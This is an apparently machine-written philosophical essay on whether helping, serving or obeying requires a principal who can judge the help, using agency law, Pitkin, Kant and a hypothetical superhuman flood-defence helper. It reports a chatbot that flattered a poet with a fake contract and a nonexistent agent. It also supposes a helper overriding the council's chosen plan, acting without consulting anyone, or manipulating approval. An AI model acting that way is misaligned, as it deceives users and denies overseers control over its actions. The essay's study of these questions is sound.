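# Whether assistance requires a principal who can judge the help

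## What does it mean to help, serve or obey someone?

Assistance is a relation in which a helper, human or machine, acts for a principal, who may be a person or a group. In most familiar cases the principal can tell, at least roughly, whether the help is any good. For example, a cook can taste the sauce that an apprentice has made, and a director can read a letter before signing it. The judging requirement is the claim that a helper can assist a principal only if the principal is able to judge the help.

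People have always taken help from those who know more than they do, such as doctors and lawyers. Artificial intelligence may greatly widen this gap in knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes the company's project as creating non-human entities whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed human ones. A superhuman helper would understand far more than any person in almost every field. Its principals could not follow many of its reasons, and neither could the engineers and auditors they now turn to for a second opinion. What such a system did for people might still be help, but it might also be paternalism (deciding for people, without their consent, for their own good), manipulation, or domination (holding the power to interfere in their lives at will).

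### Benefiting, helping, serving and obeying

Psychologists have studied when people help, and moral philosophers have asked when they must. Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, complain that analytic philosophers have written little about what help is. Their own account relates a helper *a*, a principal *b* and a state of affairs φ that *b* is trying to bring about. Helper *a* successfully helps *b* when *a* brings it about that, if *b* tries for φ, then φ comes true, and *b* does in fact try. In symbols, with E for "brings it about that" and A for "tries to bring it about that":

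[a : b]φ = E_a(A_b φ → φ) ∧ A_b φ

The main example is a father watching his one-year-old learn to eat with a spoon. When the spoon misses, the father puts the food in the child's mouth. On this account he also helps when the spoon lands and he does nothing, because he stood ready to make the attempt succeed. The child must be trying to feed himself, since otherwise the father is merely feeding him.

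The formula does not include what the child thinks of the help. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela had proposed a stricter definition, on which the principal must also accept the helper's contribution, though he conceded that it was too strong. Bottazzi and Troquard drop this condition, citing three-year-olds who override an adult's request when it doesn't suit the adult's goal, and a defender who accidentally deflects an opponent's shot into the net. The defender is a doubtful example of help, and Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, use a definition that excludes him, on which a helper contributes to another's goal while predicting that the action will benefit that person. Even Tuomela's condition does not require the principal to be able to judge the help, since a patient can accept an operation she cannot assess.

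All these accounts tie help to an aim, and a helper can get the aim wrong. Bottazzi and Troquard recall a Norwegian television advertisement in which a jogger stretches against his car near the edge of a cliff. A passing driver concludes that the man is trying to push the car over, stops, and pushes it over for him. The jogger presumably did not find this helpful, but Bottazzi and Troquard see an aspect of helping behaviour in it because the driver acted on what he thought the jogger was trying to do.

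Helping someone, unlike benefiting them, requires that they have an aim. Someone who holds a door for a neighbour struggling through it with a box is helping the neighbour. A grandmother who opens a savings account for a newborn benefits the child, although the child is not trying to do anything that the money would advance.

Serving someone also involves taking their direction. An estate agent who sells a house for its owner acts in the owner's name and follows the owner's instructions about price and timing. In *Defining agency and its scope*, the legal scholar DeMott (2015) describes the common-law relation in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. The agent owes her loyalty and must interpret her instructions as he reasonably believes she would want when he acts. DeMott calls such an agent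 an extension of the principal. Some others who owe loyalty, such as many trustees, are substitutes who decide on the beneficiary's behalf what is best.

Courts have decided cases on the difference between helping and serving. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot measure could not defend it on appeal as agents of the state's people. The sponsors may well have been helping voters by promoting a measure the voters had approved, but they were not serving them, because they "answer to no one", as the Court put it. Under the definition that the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, offers to juries in *4.4 Agent and Principal*, the principal needs only a right to control how the agent performs the services and does not have to exercise it.

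Knowles's *The Domain of Authority* quotes the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who says that obeying means doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". A removal worker who carries a piano up to the attic because the customer told him to is obeying. If he would have taken it there anyway because the attic is the driest room, he and the customer merely agree. He can also obey without helping, for example if the attic floor cannot bear the piano's weight.

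In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers a similar range of targets for AI systems, including a person's instructions, the intentions behind those instructions, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, and the person's objective interests. These correspond roughly to the four relations, with instructions matching obeying, interests matching benefiting, and helping and serving falling in between. Gabriel uses King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, to illustrate the problem with following instructions literally. He also worries that relying on informed preferences requires somebody to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. If the helper applies that filter, it matters a great deal whether anyone else can check it.

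### What an AI assistant is

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains, "in line with the user's expectations". The assistant should therefore avoid surprising the user as well as follow instructions. To do this, it has to keep track of how likely the user thinks it is to take different actions, avoid those the user considers unlikely, and check in first if one of those looks better. For instance, an assistant booking a restaurant asks about cuisine and timing, checks the user's calendar, and offers some options before making the reservation.

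The clause about expectations is hard to apply to a superhuman assistant, whose best route will often be one the user has never thought of and so does not expect. Checking in first removes the surprise, but it doesn't help the user tell whether the proposal is good. People can expect something without being able to assess it. Airline passengers, for example, expect the pilot to use the instruments, but few could say whether the pilot is using them well. The clause is therefore weaker than a requirement that the user be able to judge the help, though it does require the assistant to take the user's state of mind into account.

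Gabriel and colleagues also define an assistant by its function. On their view, a system that sends an email its user would not have expected is malfunctioning but is still an assistant. Their definition includes no moral conditions, so an assistant need not promote anyone's autonomy or well-being. They intended the definition for ethical and political discussion and did not claim that it captures how people ordinarily use the word. It therefore cannot settle whether an assistant, in the ordinary sense, must have a principal who can judge its help.

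The companies that build these systems ask for a mixture of the four relations. Anthropic wants its models' helpfulness to go beyond "naive instruction-following" and tells them to attend to the principal's immediate wants, underlying goals, unstated standards and autonomy, and to a user's long-term well-being. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. Fixing the bug the user's way is serving, with some obedience, while attending to the user's well-being is closer to benefiting. OpenAI is more wary of benefiting. It explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. The models are supposed to follow a chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result.

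OpenAI has since moved somewhat from instructions towards intentions. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI asks models to understand human intentions and values well enough to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new text's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A helper that did this well would increase its principal's ability to judge. In the same revision, OpenAI began calling the model GPT instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

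### Judging the help and refusing it

Suppose a homeowner pays someone to mend her roof. If she knows roofing, she can judge the work by understanding, which means inspecting it and following the roofer's reasons for doing it that way. If she knows nothing about roofs, she can judge by results, waiting for rain and then checking the ceiling, though rain may not come for months. She can also judge by proxy, which means relying on a third party or a checking procedure that can assess the work. She could send up a surveyor, for example, but she then depends on the surveyor being reliable.

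The power to dismiss a helper is separate from the ability to judge the help, and people often hold that power while judging badly. Under the professional rules explained in the American Bar Association's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, a client may discharge a lawyer at any time, with or without cause, though she must pay what she owes. She does not have to show that she understood the case, and the lawyer she dismisses may be excellent. However, a client with severely diminished capacity may lack the legal power to discharge a lawyer, and the lawyer may then take protective steps. English law protects bad decisions more generally. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise.

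A principal may also be able to judge help without being able to refuse it. A defendant who is a trained lawyer may see that her court-appointed counsel is handling the case badly, but whether she can dismiss him depends on local law. Her ability to judge his work depends on what she can find out, not on whether she has the power to dismiss him. A proposal that people keep a veto over a superhuman helper therefore leaves open whether they could use it wisely.

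### The council and the river

Suppose a town has a 4% chance of a serious river flood each year, and its council asks a superhuman helper to protect it. The helper finds two plans but can carry out only one. The first is a higher river wall, which would cut the yearly chance of a serious flood to 2%. The councillors can assess this plan because their engineer can check the wall's height and foundations. The second plan would cut the chance to 0.5%, but neither the councillors nor their engineer can follow it, so they have only the helper's word for that figure. Suppose also that the two plans cost the same and that all the figures are correct.

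They would learn slowly from results. If each year's chance of a serious flood is independent of the last, the probability of going thirty years without one is about 29% if the council does nothing (0.96 to the power of 30), 55% with the wall and 86% with the second plan. Thirty years without a serious flood would be some evidence that the second plan was working, but a town with only the new wall would also have a better than even chance of avoiding one for that long.

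If the council simply wants fewer floods, a helper would recommend the second plan, which leaves a quarter of the risk that the wall would leave. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sensibly proposes that AI systems should connect a request to the goals behind it, and separate the outcome a person wants from the method they are currently pursuing. A helper who did this for the council would be less committed to building a wall, but might also discover further goals. Perhaps the councillors want a defence that they can repair themselves and explain to the voters. If they want that badly enough, the wall may be the better way to help them.

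To serve the council, the helper should first put both options to the councillors, say plainly that they will not be able to understand the second, and carry out whichever they choose. If the river is rising and there is no time to ask, the helper would probably build the wall, because the council would expect it.

What an obedient helper should do depends on the words of the order. "Protect the town from floods" does not specify a plan, so the helper would have to ask for a further order. If the council then says "build the wall", obedience means building it, even though the helper knows that this leaves the town with four times the risk. If the council says "do whatever you think best", obedience means following the second plan, though the order itself does very little to determine that choice. A helper who aimed to benefit people would choose the second plan even if the council had never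 asked for help.

### Three versions of the judging requirement

Would the second plan be assistance? Someone who doubts it could have any of three objections in mind.

On the conceptual version of the judging requirement, help that the principal cannot judge is not assistance. A helper whose work the council could not judge might benefit the town, but it would not be assisting the council. The forum essay *On the Nature of Help* takes this view, maintaining that the benefit "needs to be measured and requested" by whoever receives it. The essay also denies that paid work is help, which would exclude the work of most lawyers and all estate agents, so it is better evidence that some people hold the view than that the view fits ordinary usage.

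In the moral version, the second plan would be assistance, but giving it would be wrong, perhaps because it would mean deciding for the councillors or steering them into approving something they had no means of thinking through. In the practical version, the second plan may be assistance and there may be nothing wrong with it, but nobody is in a position to know this, so the council would be foolish to rely on it.

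The conceptual, moral and practical versions of the claim need different arguments. One clear case of a person receiving help they could not judge would refute the conceptual version but not the moral one. A trustworthy method of checking the plan would answer the practical version if judging by proxy counts. It would not satisfy a stricter critic who accepts only judging by understanding, so it matters which kind of judging an argument requires.

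Arguments about superhuman helpers often shift from one version to another. A councillor who says "we could never tell whether it was working, so it wouldn't really be helping us" moves from the practical version to the conceptual one without giving a reason. The plan's defenders can make the same mistake. If they reply that the town will flood less often, they have shown only that the plan would benefit the town, which a councillor with a moral objection never denied.

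## Can someone be helped who cannot judge the help?

A nurse who vaccinates a two-month-old does the baby a great deal of good that it cannot appreciate. But the nurse, like the grandmother with her savings account, only benefits the baby and does not assist it, because the baby has no aim that the vaccine advances. The case is therefore not a counterexample to the conceptual version of the judging requirement, although it looks like an obvious one.

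Babies do have some aims. A hungry newborn roots for the breast, and a mother who guides its mouth to the nipple is helping it to feed. The newborn knows nothing about technique, but it can tell whether milk arrives, and cries if none does. Infants are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because a baby with an aim can usually notice whether it got what it wanted. When it can notice nothing, as with the vaccine, it usually has no aim for anyone to help with. Its parents and doctor can judge both the feeding and the vaccine.

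Unconscious patients make a better counterexample, because people keep their aims when they lose consciousness. Suppose a man has told everyone that he wants his daughter beside him when he dies. He falls into a coma while she is abroad, and a nurse keeps him alive overnight until her flight lands. He dies the next day without waking. The nurse helped him get what he wanted, although he could never judge what she did. His doctors could judge it. "Help" seems a better word here than "benefit", since it is hard to say how the extra night made an unconscious man better off. Bottazzi and Troquard's formula would exclude this case if it requires him to be trying at that moment. But then nobody could help a sleeping novelist finish her book by rescuing the manuscript from a fire, which suggests that the formula is too narrow.

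Animals are a harder case for the judging requirement, because its defenders can't give the reply they might give about the man, that he could have judged the nurse's work if he had been awake. When a vet mixes a painkiller into a lame ox's feed to help it walk, the ox may notice that walking hurts less. But it can't connect this with the vet or suspect, as the vet and the farmer can, that the drug is damaging its liver. If the ox's noticing counts as judging by results, the requirement is so weak that a superhuman helper could often meet it, since people would notice that their illnesses had gone. If it doesn't count, the ox is another counterexample. "Benefit" is again the right word for what the ox gets when the vet vaccinates it.

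Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014), in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, give animals a larger part in deciding what people do for them. They argue that domesticated animals have a good of their own and can trust, communicate and cooperate, and that justice requires people to treat them as fellow citizens. Two of their examples are Bill and Lou, oxen who ploughed for ten years at Green Mountain College in Vermont. When Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work in a yoke with a new partner. In cases like this, an animal's agency depends on people who can read its behaviour and are willing to act on it. Kymlicka and Donaldson would not let anyone force domesticated animals out of human society, but they would let the animals explore ways of leaving it, and opening a gate is one way to find out whether an ox wants to.

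### Whose idea of the good

People who interpret someone's behaviour can easily substitute their own idea of a good life for that person's. Kant ruled this out. In *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, Baron and Fahmy quote his statement in the Doctrine of Virtue that I can benefit another person "only in accordance with his concepts of happiness". Kant says I do him no good by forcing a gift on him because I think it ought to make him happy. In brackets, he makes an exception for young children and the insane.

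This makes benefiting an adult similar to helping her, because the benefactor has to promote ends that she counts as part of her happiness. But Kant's rule doesn't require her to understand the means. If a friend wants to open a bakery, I can benefit her by buying her an oven, even if she could never understand how it works.

Baron and Fahmy explain the exception for children by appealing to the adults they will become. Promoting a child's happiness includes helping the child set and pursue ends later, so a parent may promote ends the child does not yet endorse, such as being able to have a satisfying career. This explanation would not let a superhuman helper treat adults as children merely because it knew far more than they did, since adults already set their own ends.

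Another of Kant's qualifications could matter more. He says I may refuse people many things they think will make them happy, if I disagree and they have no right to demand them from me. Between neighbours this is mostly harmless, because a person can ask someone else. But if people relied on a superhuman helper for nearly everything, it could greatly influence their lives just by refusing requests.

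Kant's exception is also too hasty about people with cognitive disabilities. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued in 2009 that a trustee can help even someone with a severe disability form a personal notion of the good. In *Supported Decision-Making*, McCarthy and Howard quote their comparison of the trustee's reasoning to a prosthetic limb. An artificial leg does some of the work of a missing one without supplanting it, and a trustee can likewise do part or all of a person's thinking without replacing her ideas with the trustee's. The aim is for her to arrive at a view of her own good and live by it, and this counts as help if the view really is hers.

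It can be very hard to establish whether a trustee is expressing the person's own view. McCarthy and Howard cite Kristina Chew, whose autistic son Charlie is minimally verbal. Chew writes that she may be very wrong about what he experiences, that he may never be able to tell her, and that the difficulty tempts people to replace his voice with their own. An outsider might not be able to tell a trustee who expressed Charlie's view perfectly from one who had made it up.

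Silvers and Francis would limit the trustee to simulating the capacity that the person lacks. They compare this limit to the rules of sprinting, which ban wheeled devices. A superhuman helper's reasoning would surely exceed the limit. McCarthy and Howard see no need for it, since medical decisions are not a race and most people deliberate with others anyway. They compare a trustee to an octopus's arm, which explores with some discretion while the brain coordinates it. As a safeguard, they would require the trustee to publicly defend each decision in terms of the patient's own outlook. The patient must have a chance to contest the decision, and can reject the trustee without giving a reason.

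This doesn't require the patient to judge whether a treatment is medically sound, but it does require other people to take her wishes seriously. In *Doe v. District of Columbia* (2007), a US appeals court allowed decisions about surgery for patients who had never had legal capacity to rest on a good-faith belief about their best interests. McCarthy and Howard object that the plaintiffs had expressed clear wishes about the surgery. Under the court's rule, a surgeon may well benefit such a patient, but would help her only by luck.

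### The broken cup

Adults who can speak also ask for things that won't get them what they want. In *When kids know better* (2013), the psychologists Alia Martin and Kristina Olson tested how three-year-olds respond to such requests. The objects they used included a normal cup and a broken one, and a working marker and a dried-out one, according to Yale Daily News. Once the children knew which objects worked, an experimenter named a task, such as pouring water, and asked for one of a pair.

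In the first experiment, 19 children handed over the requested object on 97.4% of trials when it worked and on 31.6% when it did not, according to BPS Research Digest (2013). When they withheld an object that did not work, they passed the working one instead, often explaining why.

To test whether the children just liked handing over things that worked, Martin and Olson had the experimenter ask for objects to throw in the bin. The children tended to give her whatever she asked for. In a third experiment, they usually withheld a broken cup when she wanted it for an ordinary purpose but handed it over when she wanted to cut a circle in play dough, which a cup with a hole in the bottom can still do. Anderson and Martin (2023), in *What you really want*, found a similar pattern in 40 two-year-olds, using blocks that did or did not make a tube play music.

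So very young children will set a request aside to serve its purpose. However, the experimenter in these studies could judge the help just by pouring the water, and the child's only advantage was knowing a fact that could be stated in one sentence. The experiments are good evidence that helping differs from obeying, but they provide almost none about helpers whose reasons nobody else could follow.

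Children are more cautious when they have to weigh a person's wishes against her health. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, a hundred five-year-olds were willing to give fruit snacks, but not carrots, to someone who had asked for chocolate that would make her sick. Fruit snacks were presumably closer to what she wanted. Children also take the relationship into account. In *Children's expectations of paternalistic helping*, 502 children aged three to twelve heard about a character who unknowingly asks for a broken cup. They expected a second character to hand over an unbroken one, but were less likely to expect this if the two were enemies. Someone who cannot judge the help will often find it hard to tell whether the helper is a friend.

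### Assistance with a life plan

A request for a cup has a purpose, which usually has some further purpose behind it. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, follow these purposes up to a person's life plan. An AI system is assistive, on their account, if it enables someone to advance the plans and projects that matter to her. They build on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who assess people's lives by what they are able to be and do. Reading books of her own choice might be one such "functioning" for an older woman. Whether she can do it depends on the resources she can get (*x*), her own characteristics, such as eyesight (*c*), the society she lives in, which may or may not have libraries (*s*), and how she uses what she has (*f*). Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all combinations of functionings, *b*, that she could reach:

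Q = {b : b = f(x; s, c) for some f and x available to her}

A function *v* then scores each combination on each of her goals, without adding the scores into a total. She may have reason to pursue only those lives in *Q* that no other available life beats. If she cares about reading and her family, the best lives open to her might score (6, 4) and (3, 7). A device that read aloud to her and opened up a life scoring (6, 7) would assist her considerably. A device that added only a life scoring (2, 3) would enlarge *Q* without giving her anything worth choosing. She need not know anything about how either device works.

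London and Heidari confine the model to competent adults, so it does not settle the cases of infants or animals. Its *v* is also supposed to reflect a person's well-informed and considered plans. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that this kind of assistance presupposes that the person has already formed a plan. People choosing a career or a direction in life may still be finding out what they want. Ji draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard. Paul argues that some experiences change what people value, so people cannot fully assess those experiences beforehand. Callard describes aspiration as working towards a value that one does not yet fully understand.

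Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised them for months, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. By then the chatbot had supplied much of the plan it was supposed to help him with. Ji argues that people should assess assistance partly by whether it leaves them better able to understand, revise and take ownership of the future it presents to them.

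London and Heidari offer part of an answer. They hold that everyone is entitled to the basic capabilities needed to "formulate, pursue, and revise a life plan", and that it is wrong to leave a person with no available life that meets this minimum. But a helper could leave her many acceptable lives and still determine which one she comes to want. Their model would not capture this influence, because it describes her at the time of the interaction and scores her options by the values she has then.

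Kant thought it contradictory to make another person's perfection my duty, because that perfection consists in his setting his own ends. Something similar is true of someone who is still forming a plan and wants to make up her own mind. A helper cannot achieve that aim by deciding for her. To achieve it, she needs to be able to judge at least some of what the helper tells her.

### When nobody else can judge

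The best reply to the counterexamples is that somebody could judge the help in each case, even if the recipient could not. Babies have parents, patients have doctors and courts, and oxen have vets. A defender of the judging requirement could therefore require only that some competent person other than the helper be able to judge the help, but there may be no such person when the helper is superhuman.

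Suppose a ship's doctor is the only person aboard who knows any medicine. A sailor who wants to see his wife again falls unconscious, and the doctor gives him an injection that keeps him alive until they reach port. It would be odd to say that she helped him only if a second doctor was aboard to judge the injection. A second doctor could have told the crew more about the injection, but it would have had the same effect on the sailor.

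The defender could say that another doctor could have judged the injection if one had been there. But if a hypothetical judge is enough, the superhuman helper meets the requirement too, since we can imagine a second machine of equal ability. The amended requirement would then rule out almost nothing. If it demands an actual judge instead, the injection case shows that it is false.

The reply is much stronger as a practical objection. The crew have reason to trust their doctor because other doctors trained and examined her, and could review her work when the ship docks. If no person had ever been able to assess a superhuman helper's work, people would have no comparable reason to trust it. McCarthy and Howard similarly rely on outsiders, asking social workers and medical staff to challenge a trustee whose account of the patient's outlook seems wrong. But if the two sides can't resolve the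 disagreement, they think the outsiders should generally defer to the trustee.

Even people who can judge the help cannot always protect those who need it. After Lou's injury, the college decided to kill both oxen and serve them as hamburgers. A nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused, saying they would continue to consume resources. Many people could see what would be good for Bill and Lou, but the college had the authority to decide.

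Adults with a superhuman helper would also have an important advantage over oxen, because they can tell it what they want. A vet has to work out what the animal wants as well as how to bring it about. The council in the flood example can say that it wants fewer floods, but it has no one who can judge the means and their side effects. This advantage is smaller in the cases that worry Ji, where people do not yet know what they want.

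### Approval afterwards

Help does not depend on the recipient's later approval, since the man in the coma never had a chance to give it. But if a superhuman helper's principals cannot judge its work now, their later approval could perhaps serve instead, as evidence that the helper had done well. Parents often reason similarly when they tell themselves that a child will thank them one day.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the person has learned since. A patient who wakes after an operation can read her notes and ask another surgeon about them. If the council thanks its helper after thirty years without a serious flood, its only evidence is the lack of serious floods, which may have been luck.

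Help can also cause the person helped to approve of it. Suppose two parents can send their daughter to a conservatoire or to an agricultural college, and either would shape her into someone glad she had gone there. They could not use her later gladness to judge which choice was better. Ji borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit between opting for a future, which means confronting it and taking it up as one's own, and drifting into it. Ji points out that people may come to find satisfaction in a life they drifted into, or pain in one they opted for. A helper with enough influence over what people come to like could therefore win their approval for almost anything it did.

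London and Heidari avoid this problem by assessing the options a person has before she chooses. Her later gratitude therefore cannot excuse a helper who left her with no acceptable life to choose.

McCarthy and Howard propose that patients regularly have the chance to reaffirm or replace their trustee. This is more promising than a single verdict at the end, because the patient can still intervene. Even if she understands nothing of the medicine, she may also notice a loss of trust or comfort that no outsider could see. But a superhuman helper might be very good at keeping people comfortable, and so could be reaffirmed year after year while doing the rest of its work badly.

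## Does serving someone require that they can direct the work and ask for an account?

A ship's doctor who treats an unconscious sailor helps him, but it is less clear that she serves him. He has given her no instructions and cannot ask her what she is doing. Serving someone involves taking direction from them, so it seems to require more of the principal than helping does. How much more depends on whether people can direct work that they cannot judge.

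### Grooms and slaves

In *Euthyphro*, Plato separated caring for someone from serving them. Euthyphro tells Socrates that piety is the part of justice concerned with attention to the gods, and Socrates asks what kind of attention he means. Socrates points out that a groom's attention makes horses better. If piety were like that, pious people would be improving the gods, which Euthyphro denies. He means the attention that slaves give their masters (the translation on Perseus says "servants", but the Greek word means slaves). Socrates then asks what this service produces. Those who serve a physician help to produce health, and those who serve a shipbuilder help to produce a ship. Euthyphro cannot name the chief result that the gods achieve by using people as servants.

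A groom aims at the good of the horse, which has no say in what that good is, whereas a servant helps with something the master is trying to do. The groom usually also serves the horse's owner, who decides whether the horse goes to war or pulls a cart. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, similarly treat care and hierarchy as separate functions that a relationship can have. They also point out that the company providing an AI system stands between it and its user, and shapes how the two interact. An AI system that looked after its users as a groom looks after horses might therefore be serving the company.

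A superhuman helper could give either kind of attention, and might build the same flood defences either way. It would be acting like a groom if it noticed the river rising and protected the town without consulting anyone, and like a servant if it protected the town because the council had asked for fewer floods and would stop if the council told it to.

A master need not be an expert in the work, although Socrates's examples can suggest otherwise because his physicians and shipbuilders presumably know more about it than the people who serve them. A captain still serves a merchant who owns the ship but cannot sail it. The merchant knows where he wants the cargo to go, so he can say what the service is for, which Euthyphro could not say about service to the gods. Someone who had no idea what a helper's work was for would be closer to the horse in Socrates's example, which is looked after but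 does not direct the work.

### Pitkin on acting for others

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), examined what it is to act for other people, as members of a parliament do for their voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes representation as "a kind of political assistance". It is a useful kind to study here, because people have argued for centuries about whether representatives should do what voters want or what they themselves think best. Pitkin thought that neither answer was adequate alone. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

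1. Representing people means acting in their interest and using one's own judgment. Someone who only passes on their instructions is a messenger.
2. If the people are incapable of acting and judging for themselves, then whoever acts in their interest is merely taking care of them.
3. So people whom someone represents must be capable of independent action and judgment.
4. When both sides can judge, they will sometimes disagree.
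5. A representative who ignored these disagreements would be treating the people as if they had no judgment. So if he departs from their wishes, he owes them an explanation of why this is in their interest.

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, provides a good test of the second step. On Pitkin's reading, Burke saw Parliament as an elite that discovered and enacted what was best for the nation, because most people were incapable of governing themselves. He also held that Birmingham, which elected no members, had "virtual" representation through Bristol, whose members represented the trading interest the two cities shared. If Burke was right about most people, Pitkin's argument implies that Parliament was looking after them, not representing them. Birmingham may have benefited, but its inhabitants had no member of their own to instruct or ask for reasons. A superhuman helper that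 advanced a town's interests perfectly but ignored its residents' instructions and questions would treat the town the same way.

The third step does not require people to be able to judge every matter their representative handles. Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, a man who is bad with numbers. Jones would give up and probably make the wrong decision, and she sees no duty to do the same for him. So Jones can have a representative in a matter he doesn't understand. But in the article *Political Representation*, she holds that a representative must be responsive to people's wishes and should never be an independent expert.

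Suppose the council has asked for the river wall, but the helper instead carries out the second plan, which nobody in the town can understand. On Pitkin's account, it owes the councillors an explanation. It tells them that the second plan will prevent more floods than the wall would have, and that they had seemed to care most about floods. If they most wanted a defence they could repair themselves, they will know at once that the helper misunderstood them. They can therefore judge whether its reason is good by their own standards, even though they can't check how many floods the plan will prevent.

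Someone can be helped without meeting even this standard, which is weaker than judging by understanding. The man who wanted to see his daughter before he died could not assess any part of an explanation while he was in a coma, but the nurse still helped him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pitkin never adequately specifies how to identify people's objective interests. A superhuman helper could exploit this gap. If the helper decides what the council's interests are, it can always explain its actions in terms of them. Having to explain itself only constrains the helper if the councillors can reply that it has their interests wrong.

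Harel and Malchai argue in *Vox Populi Vox Dei* that representing people means taking up their perspective and worldview, and that this often requires acting against their actual convictions. On this view, a helper that reasoned faithfully from the councillors' outlook might represent them by carrying out the second plan after they had voted against it. But it would be strange to say that the helper was serving them. Taking up someone's outlook is a way to work out what she would want, but it doesn't put her in charge of anything. If the helper got her outlook wrong, she might have no way to correct the mistake.

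### What the law of agency adds

Lawyers have had to define acting for someone precisely, because an agent can sign contracts that bind the principal. The standard definition of agency, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), makes the agent "subject to the principal's control". DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that this right of control distinguishes agents from others who owe loyalty. The principal can give new instructions during the work, and can end the agent's authority even if doing so breaches a contract.

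Under the Restatement, a principal can usually revoke an agent's authority even if she has promised not to. The main exception is a power given as security. For example, a borrower who gives a lender the power to sell her car if she fails to repay cannot simply withdraw it. But the lender holds that power for his own benefit, and the Restatement distinguishes it from an agent's authority. This is good evidence for a link between serving someone and being dismissible by them, since the power the borrower cannot take back was not meant to be used on her behalf.

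A principal does not need much expertise to control an agent. She can appoint an agent to do something if she has the legal capacity to do it herself. Someone who can legally sell her own house can therefore have an agent sell it, however little she knows about house prices. Similarly, according to the UMKC School of Law's *Essential Requisites of the Attorney-Client Relationship*, a lawyer must try to advance the client's lawful objectives "as defined by the client after consultation". The client does not have to understand the lawyer's tactics.

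Judges sometimes respond to a principal's ignorance by requiring more of the agent. DeMott describes *Martin v. Heinold Commodities* (1994), in which an Illinois court held that a commodities broker had a duty to explain its commissions and fees to prospective clients. The fees were complicated, and the clients could not get the relevant information elsewhere. Explaining the fees is a much smaller task than teaching clients to trade commodities.

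Losing mental capacity is different from lacking expertise. At common law, an agent's authority ended automatically when the principal lost capacity. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information service, cites the English case *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910) for this rule. In that case, solicitors had kept acting for a client without knowing that he had become insane, and the court made them pay the other side's costs. The rule makes sense if serving requires someone who can direct the service, but it was harsh on agents who acted in good faith and left people without an agent just when they most needed one. Under the Restatement, the authority ends only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. *A principal's mental incapacity and "termination" of the agent's authority* (Leow, 2024) proposes delaying termination to avoid unfair results.

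American states began to change the rule by statute in 1954, starting with Virginia. A durable power of attorney is a document that gives an agent authority that survives the principal's incapacity. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law for the states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, makes every power of attorney durable unless the document provides otherwise. The commissioners assumed that most people would prefer this to needing a guardian.

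A woman with advanced dementia cannot direct the daughter who holds her power of attorney, ask her for an account, or dismiss her, yet lawyers still call the daughter her agent. This is a problem for the claim that serving someone requires their continuing control. The best reply is that the mother directed the work in advance, by choosing her daughter and deciding what powers to give her. If the daughter pays the mortgage as her mother asked, she is still serving her. But decisions will come up that her mother never considered, and the more there are, the more the daughter is taking care of her mother rather than serving her. The Act's definition allows for this, since it describes the agent as acting "in the place of the principal", which sounds more like a substitute than the extension DeMott describes.

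The commissioners also expected that agents would sometimes act when the principal could not monitor them, so they set minimum duties for agents and listed other people who may ask a court to review an agent's conduct.

The Act's definition of incapacity covers people who are missing, in prison, or stuck abroad. A kidnapped accountant may understand her finances better than her agent does, but she can't manage them. By contrast, the principals of a superhuman helper could give instructions but could not judge how well the helper carried them out. Nothing in these rules suggests that they would stop being principals as a result.

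Legal rules are imperfect evidence of what serving ordinarily means. DeMott explains the requirements for agency partly by the grave consequences an agent's acts can have for the principal, and a lawyer might insist on control for that reason even if service did not require it. The rules also don't settle the legal status of AI systems. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law, and uses agency law only to analyse them.

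### The minister and the officials

Government is the most familiar case of people serving a principal who knows less than they do. The sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that a political master facing trained officials is like an amateur facing experts, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament, or a whole people with the right to hold referendums and remove officials. Yet we call these officials civil servants, and Weber too wrote of the master they serve. In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he wrote that an official's honour lies in conscientiously carrying out an order he thinks is wrong if his superior insists on it after hearing his objections.

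Weber's officials are a strong counterexample to the view that service requires judging by understanding. A health minister may have no idea how to schedule operations, but she can tell her officials to shorten the waiting lists. She directs the aims and they choose the means. (Some philosophers also justify authority as a service to those who obey it, but there the one who serves gives the orders.)

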